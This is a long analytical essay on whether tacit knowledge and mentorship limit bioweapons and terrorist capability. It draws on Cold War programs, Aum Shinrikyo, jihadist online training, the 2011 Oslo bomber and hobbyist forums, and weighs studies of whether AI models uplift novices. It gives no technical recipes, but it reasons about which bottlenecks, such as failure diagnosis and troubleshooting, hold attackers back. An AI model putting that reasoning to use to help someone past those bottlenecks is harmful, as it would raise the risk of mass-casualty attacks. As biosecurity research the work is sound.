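After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, often working on the same organisms, so that they would not sell their services abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought this sensible in the early 2000s. After studying how the institutes worked, she concluded that the policy was fine where knowledge was mostly personal, but that where it was communal, the money kept together the teams that a new weapons program would need.

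### How laboratory know-how travels

Her closest collaborator, Kathleen Vogel, reached similar conclusions from studying a former production facility in Kazakhstan. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* found that a militarily useful weapon was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure", because it also depended on the staff's accumulated experience.

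Vogel also studied civilian research, where scientists can speak more freely. One of her cases, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley retells in the interview, concerns a New York laboratory in the early 2000s. An experiment there depended on a task that students learn in ordinary courses, but some members were much better at it than others. A postdoctoral researcher came from Belgium to learn the task and could do it after about a year. After he went home, he could not do it again. The researchers suspected that a difference between the two sites was the cause but could not be sure.

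A year of mentorship had given this man the skill, and he had seen for himself that the task was possible. In Belgium, he needed someone to diagnose a problem in a laboratory where his teachers had never worked. This called for interactive troubleshooting, some of which could have happened by telephone, though it is unclear from the story whether anyone tried. This is a single secondhand case, but it suggests that a learner who has had plenty of demonstration can still fail for lack of troubleshooting.

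Vogel was cautious about turning such findings into policy. Her article *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006) argues that existing ideas about tacit knowledge were not good enough to assess the threat from former Soviet scientists. Governments needed to know how quickly those scientists' skills would fade, but nobody had a way to measure this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley later tried to work out how long expertise lasts without practice and concluded only that it depends on the environment.

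### Coordination and secrecy

The American program lasted 27 years and cost about $700 million. By the time it ended in 1969, it could research, produce and test biological weapons, but it had not produced one that suited the armed forces. About a dozen agencies had a say in its decisions, officials reorganised it repeatedly, and politicians gave it low priority. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, it also had no one like Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project and kept politicians informed about what the scientists could and could not do. Without such a person to defend the budget, projects stopped and started.

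However, the program was a low priority, and if few commanders wanted the weapons, its disappointing results are weaker evidence of how hard the work was.

The Soviet Union gave its biological weapons program high priority. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, counts 47 facilities in the nonmilitary part alone and cites an estimate by Kenneth Alibek, a former senior official, that about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked in the whole program. Much of the program had a civilian cover. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*, its main organisation was nominally civilian, but the defence ministry funded it, a lieutenant general headed it, and a military directorate supervised its work.

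Secrecy on this scale made it hard for people to ask for help. Suppose ten teams may need each other's knowledge. If any team can call any other, there are 45 direct channels, but if each may speak only to headquarters, there are ten, and every question has to go through an official who may not understand it or be allowed to pass it on. A team could spend a year on a problem that another had already solved. The Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between facilities so that no one would know too much, and advances at the better institutes did not spread to the rest.

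Fear also made technical problems harder to fix. Soviet staff who reported a failure risked punishment, so some of them faked their results, and an adviser cannot diagnose a problem without an honest account of what went wrong.

According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one by the 1960s, despite starting twenty years earlier. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, but secretly expanded its program. Over the next two decades, the program's main aim was to develop a new generation of weapons, which it never produced. She concludes that the treaty hampered illegal programs even without inspections, because the need to hide forced them to organise their work badly. The treaty may also have made programs harder to detect, which is the usual complaint about it.

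Los Alamos was also secret, so secrecy alone cannot be the explanation. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Alexander Montgomery, one of the book's reviewers, credits Robert Oppenheimer with keeping bureaucracy there to a minimum and encouraging exchange between parts of the project. A government that does not fear inspectors can fence off one large site and let people talk inside it, while an illegal program has more reason to scatter its staff and limit contact between them.

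### South Africa's small program

Smaller programs can have these problems too, even though fewer people have to coordinate. South Africa's program ran for twelve years and cost more than $30 million. Most of its scientists were well trained in a relevant field but had never worked on weapons. The need for secrecy influenced whom the program hired and how it was organised, and loyalty to the cause counted for more than technical qualifications.

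The program did have complete freedom from political and military interference, which Soviet scientists would have envied. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that its director used this freedom for personal gain and severely depleted the program's resources. She uses the case to show that scientists do not necessarily do good work when left alone. The case also illustrates another drawback of secrecy, which keeps out auditors and rivals who might notice money being diverted, as well as colleagues who might help with a problem.

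Whether the program failed is open to dispute. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in Eden and colleagues, notes that it was mainly assigned to supply weapons for assassinations, and that death squads linked to the apartheid government used them extensively. He accepts that the program as it stood might not have managed anything more ambitious, but he thinks a government with more ambitious aims would have built a different program.

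### Two claims about knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that few people have tacit knowledge, and others need years of contact and practice to acquire it. Vector, Stepnogorsk and the Belgian researcher all support this. The second is that organisations often fail to use the knowledge they already have. The late Soviet program is the clearest example, because it probably employed more people with the relevant skills than any other program in history and still did not achieve its goals.

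Mentorship directly addresses the scarcity of expertise, although slowly, but it addresses only part of the organisational problem. A good mentor who moves between teams can pass on lessons and help specialists understand each other. But a mentor cannot give people permission to talk, protect someone who reports a failure, keep the budget steady or stop a director from diverting it. An AI model that gives excellent technical advice has the same limits. In a program like the Soviet one, its advice would be only as good as the information that frightened staff were willing to give it.

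A person working alone, however, has nobody to hide results from and no other department to wait for, so the organisational failures that much of the book describes would largely disappear. But expertise would be scarcer, because one person would need all the knowledge that a team would otherwise share. If a model can supply much of that missing expertise, it could matter more to an individual or a very small group than the history of large programs suggests.

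### SecureBio's reply

The scarcity claim has recently come under attack from people who do laboratory work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, wrote with four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and drew on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from simple manual skills to the judgement of a senior scientist, which makes a series of small hurdles look like one high wall. In the essay, published in October 2026, they arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn:

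| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures with documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The authors accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers for beginners, who would often need years of practice and access to a mentor. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They think beginners can learn these in weeks because training material is widely available and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. They also note that many people have already learned them, citing the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities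 awarded in 2022. They conclude that relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy.

Much of this is persuasive, and the distinction between kinds of skill is overdue. But the graduates are weaker evidence than they look, because they had teachers, equipment and several years. They show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work in a university, which few critics deny, but not how quickly someone can learn it alone. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues, contrary to SecureBio, that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and not from reading.

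The learning times are also the authors' own estimates, and experts can be poor judges of what beginners find hard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could do what his program had done, and he said that of course it could. She then asked him to describe the work stage by stage, and at each one he thought of something else the group would have to know. He concluded that perhaps it was not so simple. Veterans of the American program reacted the same way. An interviewer who asks about every stage will hear about difficulties, so the second answer is not necessarily right. But the first answer came from someone who had stopped noticing what he knew, as Polanyi would have expected.

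Both sides think that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn, but they disagree about how often someone on the simplest route would encounter one. If nearly all the failures are common, a beginner can look up the answers, and neither a mentor nor an AI model adds much. But if some are unfamiliar, help with diagnosis could determine whether they succeed. General arguments about tacit knowledge cannot settle this disagreement, and responsible authors do not publish the details that might settle it.

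Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that beginners cannot tell whether an AI model's advice is right. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that models often gave wrong advice to the novices in a 2025 trial, which gives this claim some support.

### The programs that historians can study

The book bases a general theory on only five programs. It explains success and failure by three factors inside a program, such as management style, and five outside it, such as foreign help and political priority. With eight factors and five cases, an author can nearly always find a combination that fits. Montgomery would have liked a table comparing all the programs on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the factors interact in such complex ways that a table might oversimplify them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test.

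Hymans asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if it was organised so badly. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow that their Iraqi counterparts did not have. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this and says that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous. She credits certain institute directors and politicians who overcame the system's faults. Both accounts fit the facts she reports, and nobody can test them by rerunning the program with better management.

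The cases are also a biased sample, because historians know about programs that lasted long enough to leave documents, defectors or court records. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF review, academic studies are mostly retrospective, and detailed information is scarce, especially for terrorist groups. A group that gave up after a month would leave little trace, and so might one that succeeded on a small scale without anyone recognising it.

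Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year and has had hardly any biological attacks. Skill is therefore not enough to produce an attack, which may just be because people with the skills seldom want to use them this way. The rarity of attacks does not show how many people with the motive are held back by lack of skill.

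### Laboratory work since the Cold War

Since the American program closed in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, companies have begun to sell ready-made kits and services for many tasks that laboratories once did themselves. The claim that such tools reduce the need for expertise is known as "de-skilling". A report from Harvard's Belfer Center also makes this claim, and warns that new tools can cut the expertise, time and cost of making a biological weapon.

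Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have said the same of every major advance in biotechnology since the 1980s. She argues that new tools rarely automate a whole task and that they create new problems users must learn to solve. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Improving Intelligence on Emerging Bioweapons Threats* describes research by the sociologist Paul Martin that supports her. His case studies followed a range of biotechnologies for twenty to thirty years and found that progress was slower and less regular than talk of a revolution implies. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, Vogel warns that intelligence analysts who neglect such issues will have blind spots.

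The book cites a controversial virus experiment published in 2012 as one example of how little has changed. The scientists spent ten years preparing it and four more carrying it out, and a large team's experience went into an eight-page article. This is strong evidence that the article left a great deal out. But the team was doing something new and probably spent much of its time finding out what worked. Repeating a result usually takes less time than discovering it. SecureBio's argument is about routine work, where kits help most.

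A kit is useful largely because its manufacturer has already done the troubleshooting, and has either removed the common faults or listed them in a leaflet. As with the commercial lasers, the know-how is built into the product, but each kit covers one task, and manufacturers mostly make kits for tasks that many customers want done.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less skill, but other people still had to build and supply the laboratory, repair failed equipment and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations also covered only a narrow range of work. So the expertise moved to whoever runs the laboratory, and such an operator can see what customers ask for and turn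 some of them away.

None of the historical programs can show how much such tools would help a beginner. The late Soviet program made poor use of some early versions, but as Montgomery says, it had so many other problems that its failure is not a fair test of the tools.

### Military aims and smaller ones

The strictest standard in this literature is military. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a program as successful if it produced a weapon that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, but Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. The American and Soviet armed forces were still dissatisfied because they wanted weapons with predictable effects that would not endanger their own troops.

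Someone who does not share those requirements needs to achieve less. Hymans thinks the book underrates this, and cites an accidental release from a Soviet facility in 1979 that might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident with an unfinished product, not a working weapon, though an unfinished product might still have caused those deaths. But the facility belonged to one of the largest weapons programs ever created, so the accident shows very little about what a small group could do deliberately.

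Small groups also start with different levels of expertise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that people with no background in biology would have so much to learn that they might never succeed, that trained biologists would start with much more knowledge but might still need years, and that former weapons scientists would mainly have to recover old skills. A model that answers questions well might help the trained biologists most. They can already handle the routine work in SecureBio's table, describe a failure accurately and notice some bad advice, but they lack a colleague who has seen the problem before.

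## Violent groups and lone attackers: manuals compared with training

Violent groups seldom recruit trained biologists, let alone former weapons scientists. Most of their members start as beginners, and many have turned to manuals and videos that sympathisers posted online. *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?* (Nesser, 2008) compared how militants in Western Europe trained before and after the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, after which Al Qaeda lost its training camps. It suggests that the militants still wanted real-life training, and that many observers might have overstated the internet's role when they assumed it had replaced the camps.

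### Reading about it and doing it

Michael Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) uses two terms from ancient Greek to explain why manuals might disappoint their readers. Techne is abstract technical knowledge, which a writer can break into steps and a reader can learn from the page. It is much the same as explicit knowledge. Metis is practical knowledge that people gain by doing something repeatedly in a particular place. It overlaps with tacit knowledge, but it also includes cunning and familiarity with local conditions, some of which could be written down.

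Most of the evidence comes from fieldwork that Kenney did in 2007 and described in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2008). He interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including activists, a few current or former militants, police and intelligence officers, journalists and scholars, and read court documents. A former London police official compared working from online instructions to assembling furniture for the first time from the leaflet in the box. A Spanish police inspector thought that people would find it much harder to get involved if they didn't know anyone who could teach them. A British analyst said that several recent plots seemed to have involved a more experienced member who dominated the group and taught the others.

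Kenney also spent most of a day reviewing online manuals with an explosives expert who advised the British and American governments. The expert called many of the instructions "absolute rubbish" and estimated that for every set that worked, four or five did not. He could see the mistakes but thought a novice would miss them. Kenney added that anyone able to spot them would have little need for the manual. He warned that the sample was small and asked for more systematic studies.

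Readers can fail for two reasons that this evidence does not separate. If the instructions are wrong, better instructions would help, and so would an adviser who could say which ones to trust. Readers who fail with correct instructions because they have never done the work need practice. Kenney thought that both problems were common, but his interviews cannot show how much each contributed. The laser study also left it unclear whether the published articles were any good. The difference matters for AI because a model that could reliably identify the good documents in a poor collection would make the collection usable without giving anyone a manual skill.

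Kenney mentions some exceptions. The bombers in Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005 reportedly worked from instructions they had downloaded, though published accounts don't make clear whether they practised first. Kenney reports 45 deaths in Casablanca, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the destructive impact of such weapons had so far been limited.

*Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a shorter article with the same title in the National Institute of Justice Journal, gives examples of metis that did not work in a new setting, as happened to the Belgian researcher when he went home. Al Qaeda originally wanted two veterans of its Afghan camps to be pilots in the September 2001 attacks. They had fought in Bosnia but struggled to rent an apartment in California, learn English and complete flying lessons. The organisation replaced them as pilots with men who had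 lived in Germany for years.

Education did not make up for a lack of experience either. Medical doctors carried out the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007. The group behind the far deadlier London bombings of 2005 included two men who had trained in Pakistan.

Militants need to rehearse to become competent, but each rehearsal also risks alerting neighbours and police. Some trainers therefore put off live practice until the last day of a course, which keeps the course secret but leaves students no time to learn from their mistakes. Suicide attacks make learning harder still, because the people who would have learned most from an operation die in it. By contrast, a laser builder whose first attempt failed could telephone someone and try again the next morning.

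### An online library with few teachers

In *The Internet* (2008), Anne Stenersen, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, examined the material itself and asked whether Al Qaeda was running a "virtual training camp", with organised teaching as well as documents. In late 2004, the largest collection held around 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages, and about 50 English books and articles. Its page had received more than 390,000 visits by April 2007.

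Nearly all of this came from open sources. Some of the writers were veterans of the Afghan war, while others were internet activists with little or no fighting experience. One forum member, who claimed to have studied nuclear weapons online for two years, wrote almost 800 pages on them. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, by contrast, had doctorates and received expert feedback.

Videos could have filled some of the gaps by showing people at work. By January 2007, Stenersen had found 27 instruction videos that militants or their supporters had made at least in part. Twenty were clearly better than the rest, and 19 of those came from Hezbollah, a Lebanese group outside the Al Qaeda network. Even the good ones relied on a lot of prior knowledge, and a forum member complained that one of them "does not explain a thing" to people without advanced skills.

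The forums were the closest thing to interactive troubleshooting, since members could post questions and get answers. In December 2006, one of the largest forums had about 19,000 threads, with about 750 of them (4%) in the section on equipment and preparation. Most of the self-appointed trainers there seemed to have little practical experience, much like the go-betweens in the laser study, who had never done the work themselves. Gaining a reputation as an expert was apparently not hard, and mistakes in the manuals often went unchallenged because the other members knew no more than the author.

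Everybody knew that intelligence services watched the forums, so experienced militants had good reason to stay away. People with experience in a lawful hobby can answer questions openly. At least one militant who had taught in training camps did answer questions on several forums, as his comrades in a Lebanese jihadist group revealed after he died. Stenersen studied only public sites, and she noted that militants might also have taught through private email and chat rooms.

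She found only one organised attempt at distance learning within the Al Qaeda network, by its Saudi branch. In 2004, the branch published 22 issues of a magazine for people who could not reach a camp. Former camp trainers wrote some of the lessons, and readers could send in questions. No other influential group copied it. Abu Mus'ab al-Suri, a leading jihadist strategist, wanted training to reach every Muslim home and recommended online manuals for the basics, but he insisted that the most dangerous practical work needed an experienced supervisor.

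Stenersen concluded that the internet was more of a "pre-school of jihad" than a university. She quotes Nesser, who had found only one possible case in Europe of a cell that developed its abilities entirely online. This shows that militants preferred training in person, but it is weaker evidence that they needed it. A camp also offers comradeship, status and confidence, so people might travel to one even if they could have learned the technical lessons at home.

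Both studies are also old. When Kenney and Stenersen wrote, good video was scarce and the available experts were mostly strangers on monitored forums. Their findings show how poor the instructional material was then, and leave open how much people could learn from better material.

### What convicted offenders did online

In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), Gill, Corner and colleagues counted how many militants used the material, which interviews and surveys of websites cannot show. They collected court documents, press reports and other public sources on 223 people who were convicted of terrorism in the United Kingdom, or died carrying out an attack there, between 1990 and 2014. They left out Irish republicans, whose online activity the press rarely mentioned, and people who had gone to fight abroad.

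| Behaviour | Share of the 223 offenders |
|---|---|
| Learned online about some aspect of what they intended to do | 54% |
| Prepared for an attack with online resources | 32% |
| Communicated online with other radicals | 29% |
| Attended a terrorist training site | 22% |
| Used online resources to get past a hurdle in planning an attack | 10% |

The share who learned online rose to 76% among offenders since 2012. Gill and colleagues were unsurprised, because people used the internet for nearly everything by then.

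The 10% figure is probably the most relevant to troubleshooting, but it counts people who looked for help, whether or not the help worked. The example given is the 2007 attacks in London and Glasgow, whose perpetrators had researched techniques online. Those attacks failed, and Kenney used them to illustrate education without experience. The other figures don't measure success either. Only 14% of the convictions related to a completed attack, and about half were for support such as raising money or spreading propaganda.

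Online learning and personal contact usually went together. Offenders who had learned online were much more likely to have met other activists in person, with an odds ratio of 4.39. The article describes this as 4.39 times more likely, which overstates the difference because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If, hypothetically, 35% of the offenders who did not learn online had met other activists, their odds would be 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Multiplying by 4.39 gives odds of about 2.36, which is a probability of 70%, so the online learners would be twice as likely to have met other activists.

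Among people who plotted an attack, those who had been to training camps were also more likely to have learned online. This suggests that most offenders learned from other people as well as online. But keen and well-connected people may just be more likely to do both, in which case neither source of learning need depend on the other.

Text should matter most to lone attackers, because they have nobody to ask. But the article contradicts itself about them. In its results, lone attackers had 2.64 times the odds of learning online that cell members had, while its summary lists cell membership among the factors associated with more online learning. The detailed results look more plausible, since the discussion explains them by the wider range of skills within a cell, but they deserve some caution. The article also cites earlier work by two of its authors, which found that the internet had changed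 how lone attackers learned without increasing their number.

The count may be too high or too low. Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017), in *Same Kind of Different*, asked whether a crude search that confuses more than it clarifies should count as learning, and pointed out that too much information can be as unhelpful as none. One offender in the data had 17,779 computer files of ideological material and is unlikely to have read them all. Conversely, if one member of a cell downloads a document and passes it round by hand, the others may appear never to have used the internet. Gill and colleagues also had to treat missing information as a "no", because newspapers rarely report what an offender did not do. Their sample excludes plots that the police disrupted without a conviction and people who tried, failed and were never noticed.

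### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the best-known group to attempt biological weapons, had far more to work with than books. It began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, became a doomsday cult and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Yuki, Hough and colleagues studied its weapons programs in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Nobody seems to have questioned these leaders in detail about the biological program before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapon, which had killed people.

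The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody, while its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the head of the biological program had a relevant first degree and had gone on to doctoral studies, and another senior member was a physician. They could read the scientific literature, and Danzig's team suspects that in one project they were trying to follow a published method. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the team's study, thinks they almost certainly lacked the ability to do so. The program's head had trained in a neighbouring field, and there is no sign that he had an experienced colleague to correct him. The cult sought such help for its chemical program in late 1994, when it tried and failed to recruit Russian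 weapons engineers.

Aum Shinrikyo's management made learning harder. About a dozen people around the leader, Shoko Asahara, carried out the attacks themselves and even drove the trucks. Most had already taken part in serious crimes, so they could hardly leave. This protected the group's secrecy, but the people doing the work were also competing for Asahara's approval. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), they often exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects. Frightened Soviet scientists had also faked their results. In 1990, Aum used its product even though its own tests had given no sign that it worked.

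The cult was also easily distracted. Members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and Bleek remarks on their short attention spans. They still returned to biological weapons after each failure, which Danzig found striking. But they did little to work out why their attempts failed, so they learned little from new ones.

Fear of the police also delayed the cult. In 1990, officers arrested three leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on it. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its facilities and did not restart the biological work until 1992. Danzig's team described the police investigation of the cult as "remarkably lax", but even occasional contact with the authorities interrupted the practice its members badly needed.

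Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the case as evidence that money, dedicated staff and strong motivation are not enough, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats it as another failure of organisation. The case fits both views. Bleek thinks any of several obstacles could have stopped the program. If so, removing one, even the lack of a mentor, might not have changed the result.

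The chemical program offers a partial comparison, since it had the same leader, money and need for secrecy. Danzig said that biological work had required a "hands-on feel" that the cult lacked, whereas people with suitable training could follow written chemical procedures. But the programs also differed in ways unrelated to skill, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of experience. A good mentor could probably have told the biological team early on that its product was worthless, but Asahara might not have listened. He eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

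### The Norwegian attacker of 2011

The strongest evidence that a person can build a weapon without a teacher is the July 2011 attack on Oslo, in which an extremist with no formal scientific training used a bomb he had built after studying online sources. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use his case to challenge the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from biological weapons.

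*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, describes how the attacker took his project from the first idea to a working device. His notes, which were partly a laboratory diary and partly a guide for followers, show that he did much more than carry out instructions. He had to choose between alternatives, adapt to what he could get, and solve repeated unexpected problems, all without an apprenticeship.

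Brent and McKelvey break the attacker's success down into separate abilities, such as choosing between options and troubleshooting, and argue that someone could put useful guidance on each into words. They also argue that his work was more complex than much of the laboratory work in biology that people assume needs a teacher. If so, a determined person with good written guidance might learn such laboratory work too. They tested three AI models from 2024 in conversation and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user. They therefore think that developers who count on tacit knowledge as a barrier underestimate the risk, and they want new benchmarks that test for the abilities they identified.

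The argument is a good answer to the claim that beginners always need a mentor, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It is also right that much of what people call tacit has simply not been written down, as Collins came to accept in the laser study.

However, the case does not show that text is enough. The attacker also practised and solved his own problems, which is how Kenney says people acquire metis. Kenney and RAND both think that experience matters, and they differ mainly on whether a determined person can get enough of it alone. Readers also can't always use guidance that has been put into words, as Polanyi's bicycle formula shows.

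The weakest part of the argument is the step from the attacker's work to biology. Complexity is a poor measure of how much unwritten skill a task requires, because a task with many complicated stages can tolerate a beginner's errors, while a short one can depend on manual skill that takes months to learn. Danzig's remarks on Aum suggest that the two fields differ in how much unwritten skill they require, although SecureBio would reply that plenty of biological work is routine. The attacker wrote in favour of biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he had any ability to make them.

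His notes also need careful reading, because he wrote them partly to encourage imitators and so had a motive to present himself as capable and the work as manageable. The bomb worked, which independently confirms that he succeeded, but the account of how he learned comes mostly from him.

### The failures nobody counted

A single success doesn't show how likely success is unless we know how many people tried. If 20 people with similar resources made a serious attempt and one succeeded, the success rate was 5%. If 2,000 tried, it was 0.05%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because most failed attempts leave no record. Brent and McKelvey picked their case because it succeeded, which is a reasonable way to show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

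A low success rate would not be very reassuring if many people tried. Suppose that 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better advice raised each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 87%. Nearly all of the 100 would still fail, and a study of typical offenders like those in Gill's data might not detect the difference.

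The Norwegian also differed from most people in these studies in ways that probably helped him. He had no superior to impress, so he had no reason to exaggerate his progress as Aum's leaders did. He could see for himself when something had gone wrong and adjust. He also practised without being stopped, which Kenney thought was becoming harder for groups under surveillance.

It would help to know how long he read before he started, how many hours he spent on the practical work and how much of that time he lost to mistakes. Someone with enough time can sometimes learn through trial and error what a mentor would have explained in an afternoon, as Kemp's centrifuge engineers did, though they had far better training. If the attacker needed many months of full-time effort, few other people would have the money, privacy and patience to copy him. An adviser who cut that to a few weeks could make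 the project possible for many more people, even if none of them became more skilled than he was.

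## Amateur technical communities: how hobbyists learn difficult work

Hobbyists also take on difficult technical projects without support from an employer or university. Unlike the Norwegian attacker, they can say what they are building and ask strangers for help. They often do this on public forums, where researchers can later count the questions, replies and participants.

### Home-built fusion devices

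Some amateurs build small nuclear fusion devices at home. The devices consume more energy than they release, so people build them mainly to learn. The hobby spread in person before it spread online. According to Popular Science's *How To Build A Home Fusion Reactor*, one enthusiast brought an almost working device to a gathering of amateur scientists at Richard Hull's home in Virginia in 1998, and other guests decided to build their own. Hull achieved fusion the next year, and the growing group founded an online forum to share what they knew.

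Jackson Oswalt of Memphis was 11 when he began watching physics videos and researching what he would need to achieve nuclear fusion, according to Guinness World Records' *12-year-old boy who achieved nuclear fusion in his playroom*. He finished a simpler device, which could not achieve fusion, the night before his school's science fair. After about another year of changes and testing, he achieved fusion in 2018, a few hours before his 13th birthday. He told Choose901, a Memphis website, that he had expected finding the parts to be the hardest stage, but getting them all to work together was harder.

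Aidan McMillan of Dallas started his fusion project at eight and took four years to finish it. *First in fusion* (Gibson, 2026), an article for Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, describes how he taught himself the physics first, sometimes looking up every word. His parents, neither of whom has a scientific background, had founded a workshop for teenagers, where he spent his weekends and holidays. Adults who knew something about the electrical hazards supervised him.

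McMillan then needed someone to confirm the result, so his mother wrote to Los Alamos. The researcher who answered, Robert Dwyer, had built a similar device as a teenager with help from Carl Willis, now a professor of nuclear engineering. Willis travelled to Dallas with a specialised instrument and measured the output while Dwyer watched remotely. Both men checked that McMillan understood the safety precautions. Willis said he made the trip because expert mentors had helped him with his hobbies when he was young.

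Hull keeps the forum's list of successful members. Since 2020 he has asked applicants for the entry-level list to post reports as they build, followed by readings and a photograph of themselves with the equipment. Anyone who claims fusion must publish full data from a run, and any member who has already achieved it may question them. These rules exist to keep out false claims, but they probably also help learners, because experienced members see the whole project and can notice a mistake that the builder has not reported.

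By early 2024, Hull's list named about 95 people or teams who had achieved fusion in 25 years, fewer than four a year. Many had plenty of help. One school's entry on the easier list took 47 students and two physicist mentors six years. Hull explicitly accepts people who receive money, equipment or professional guidance, so the list does not show how many could have succeeded with written material alone.

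The list also doesn't show how many people tried. Hull removes members from the entry-level list when they move up, and he emptied that list when he changed the rules in 2020. People who gave up before qualifying for either list don't appear at all. We therefore can't use the list to estimate a newcomer's chance of success, even roughly.

The press also filters which hobbyists the public hears about. *Do 13 year olds actually build fusion reactors?*, published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, remarks that a 13-year-old, a school laboratory and a fusion reactor make an irresistible headline. A 13-year-old who loses interest after six months gets no coverage. But the coverage also helps to recruit and encourage newcomers. Oswalt started after reading about another teenager who had succeeded, so he knew from the beginning that it could be done, as the Nth Country physicists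 did.

### A help forum in numbers

Forum logs are better evidence than a list of successes because they include questions that nobody answered. In *How Open Source software works*, Lakhani and von Hippel (2000) studied how people got help with Apache, a free program that ran more than 60% of the world's websites by 2000. Its volunteer developers did not want "a flood of trivial questions", so they referred users to a public discussion group and asked them to read the FAQ and search old conversations before posting.

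Lakhani and von Hippel analysed the group's records from 1996 to 1999. They also sent questionnaires to 1,709 people who posted in the four and a half months from October 1999, and received 336 usable replies. Most people who asked questions had checked the written material first, as the developers advised. Among infrequent posters, 79% had used the list of common questions, 78% had searched the archive, and 39% had tried books, spending more than two hours on them on average. So most of them asked because the written material had not solved their problem.

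| First reply | Questions in 1996–1999 | Questions during the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Public, same day | 32% | 34% |
| Public, next day | 17% | 18% |
| Public, two days or more | 12% | 9% |
| By private email only | Unknown | 16% |
| None | 39% had no public reply | 23% |

The replies were fast but did not always help. Of the 211 people who rated the answers they received, 18% said the replies solved their problem completely, 45% said they helped, and 37% said their problem remained unsolved. If those ratings hold for everyone who got a reply, a question had about a 49% chance (0.77 × 0.63) of getting useful help and about a 14% chance of getting a complete solution. Both figures may be too high, because only about one in six askers returned a usable questionnaire, and satisfied people may have been more likely to return one.

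Questions that got no reply were not obviously less clear, less complete or more difficult than the others, so a learner could ask a good question and still get no answer. Even so, asking was worth the effort, since people spent an average of 11.5 minutes writing a question and those who got answers thought they had saved more than six hours.

One hundred people, about 2% of those who answered questions, wrote half of all the replies, and one developer answered about 2,500 questions in four years. The fusion forum is even more concentrated, with Hull crediting himself with 99.5% of its answers to common questions. A community like this can have thousands of members and still depend on a few who would be hard to replace.

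Helping took the Apache volunteers little effort. They read the group mainly to learn from other people's problems, and when they saw one they recognised, most needed no more than five minutes to reply. About two-thirds of them knew the answer because they had once had the same problem. A public forum also largely removes the need to already know someone who can help. The laser builders mostly relied on existing ties, but 97% of the Apache volunteers did not know the person they were helping.

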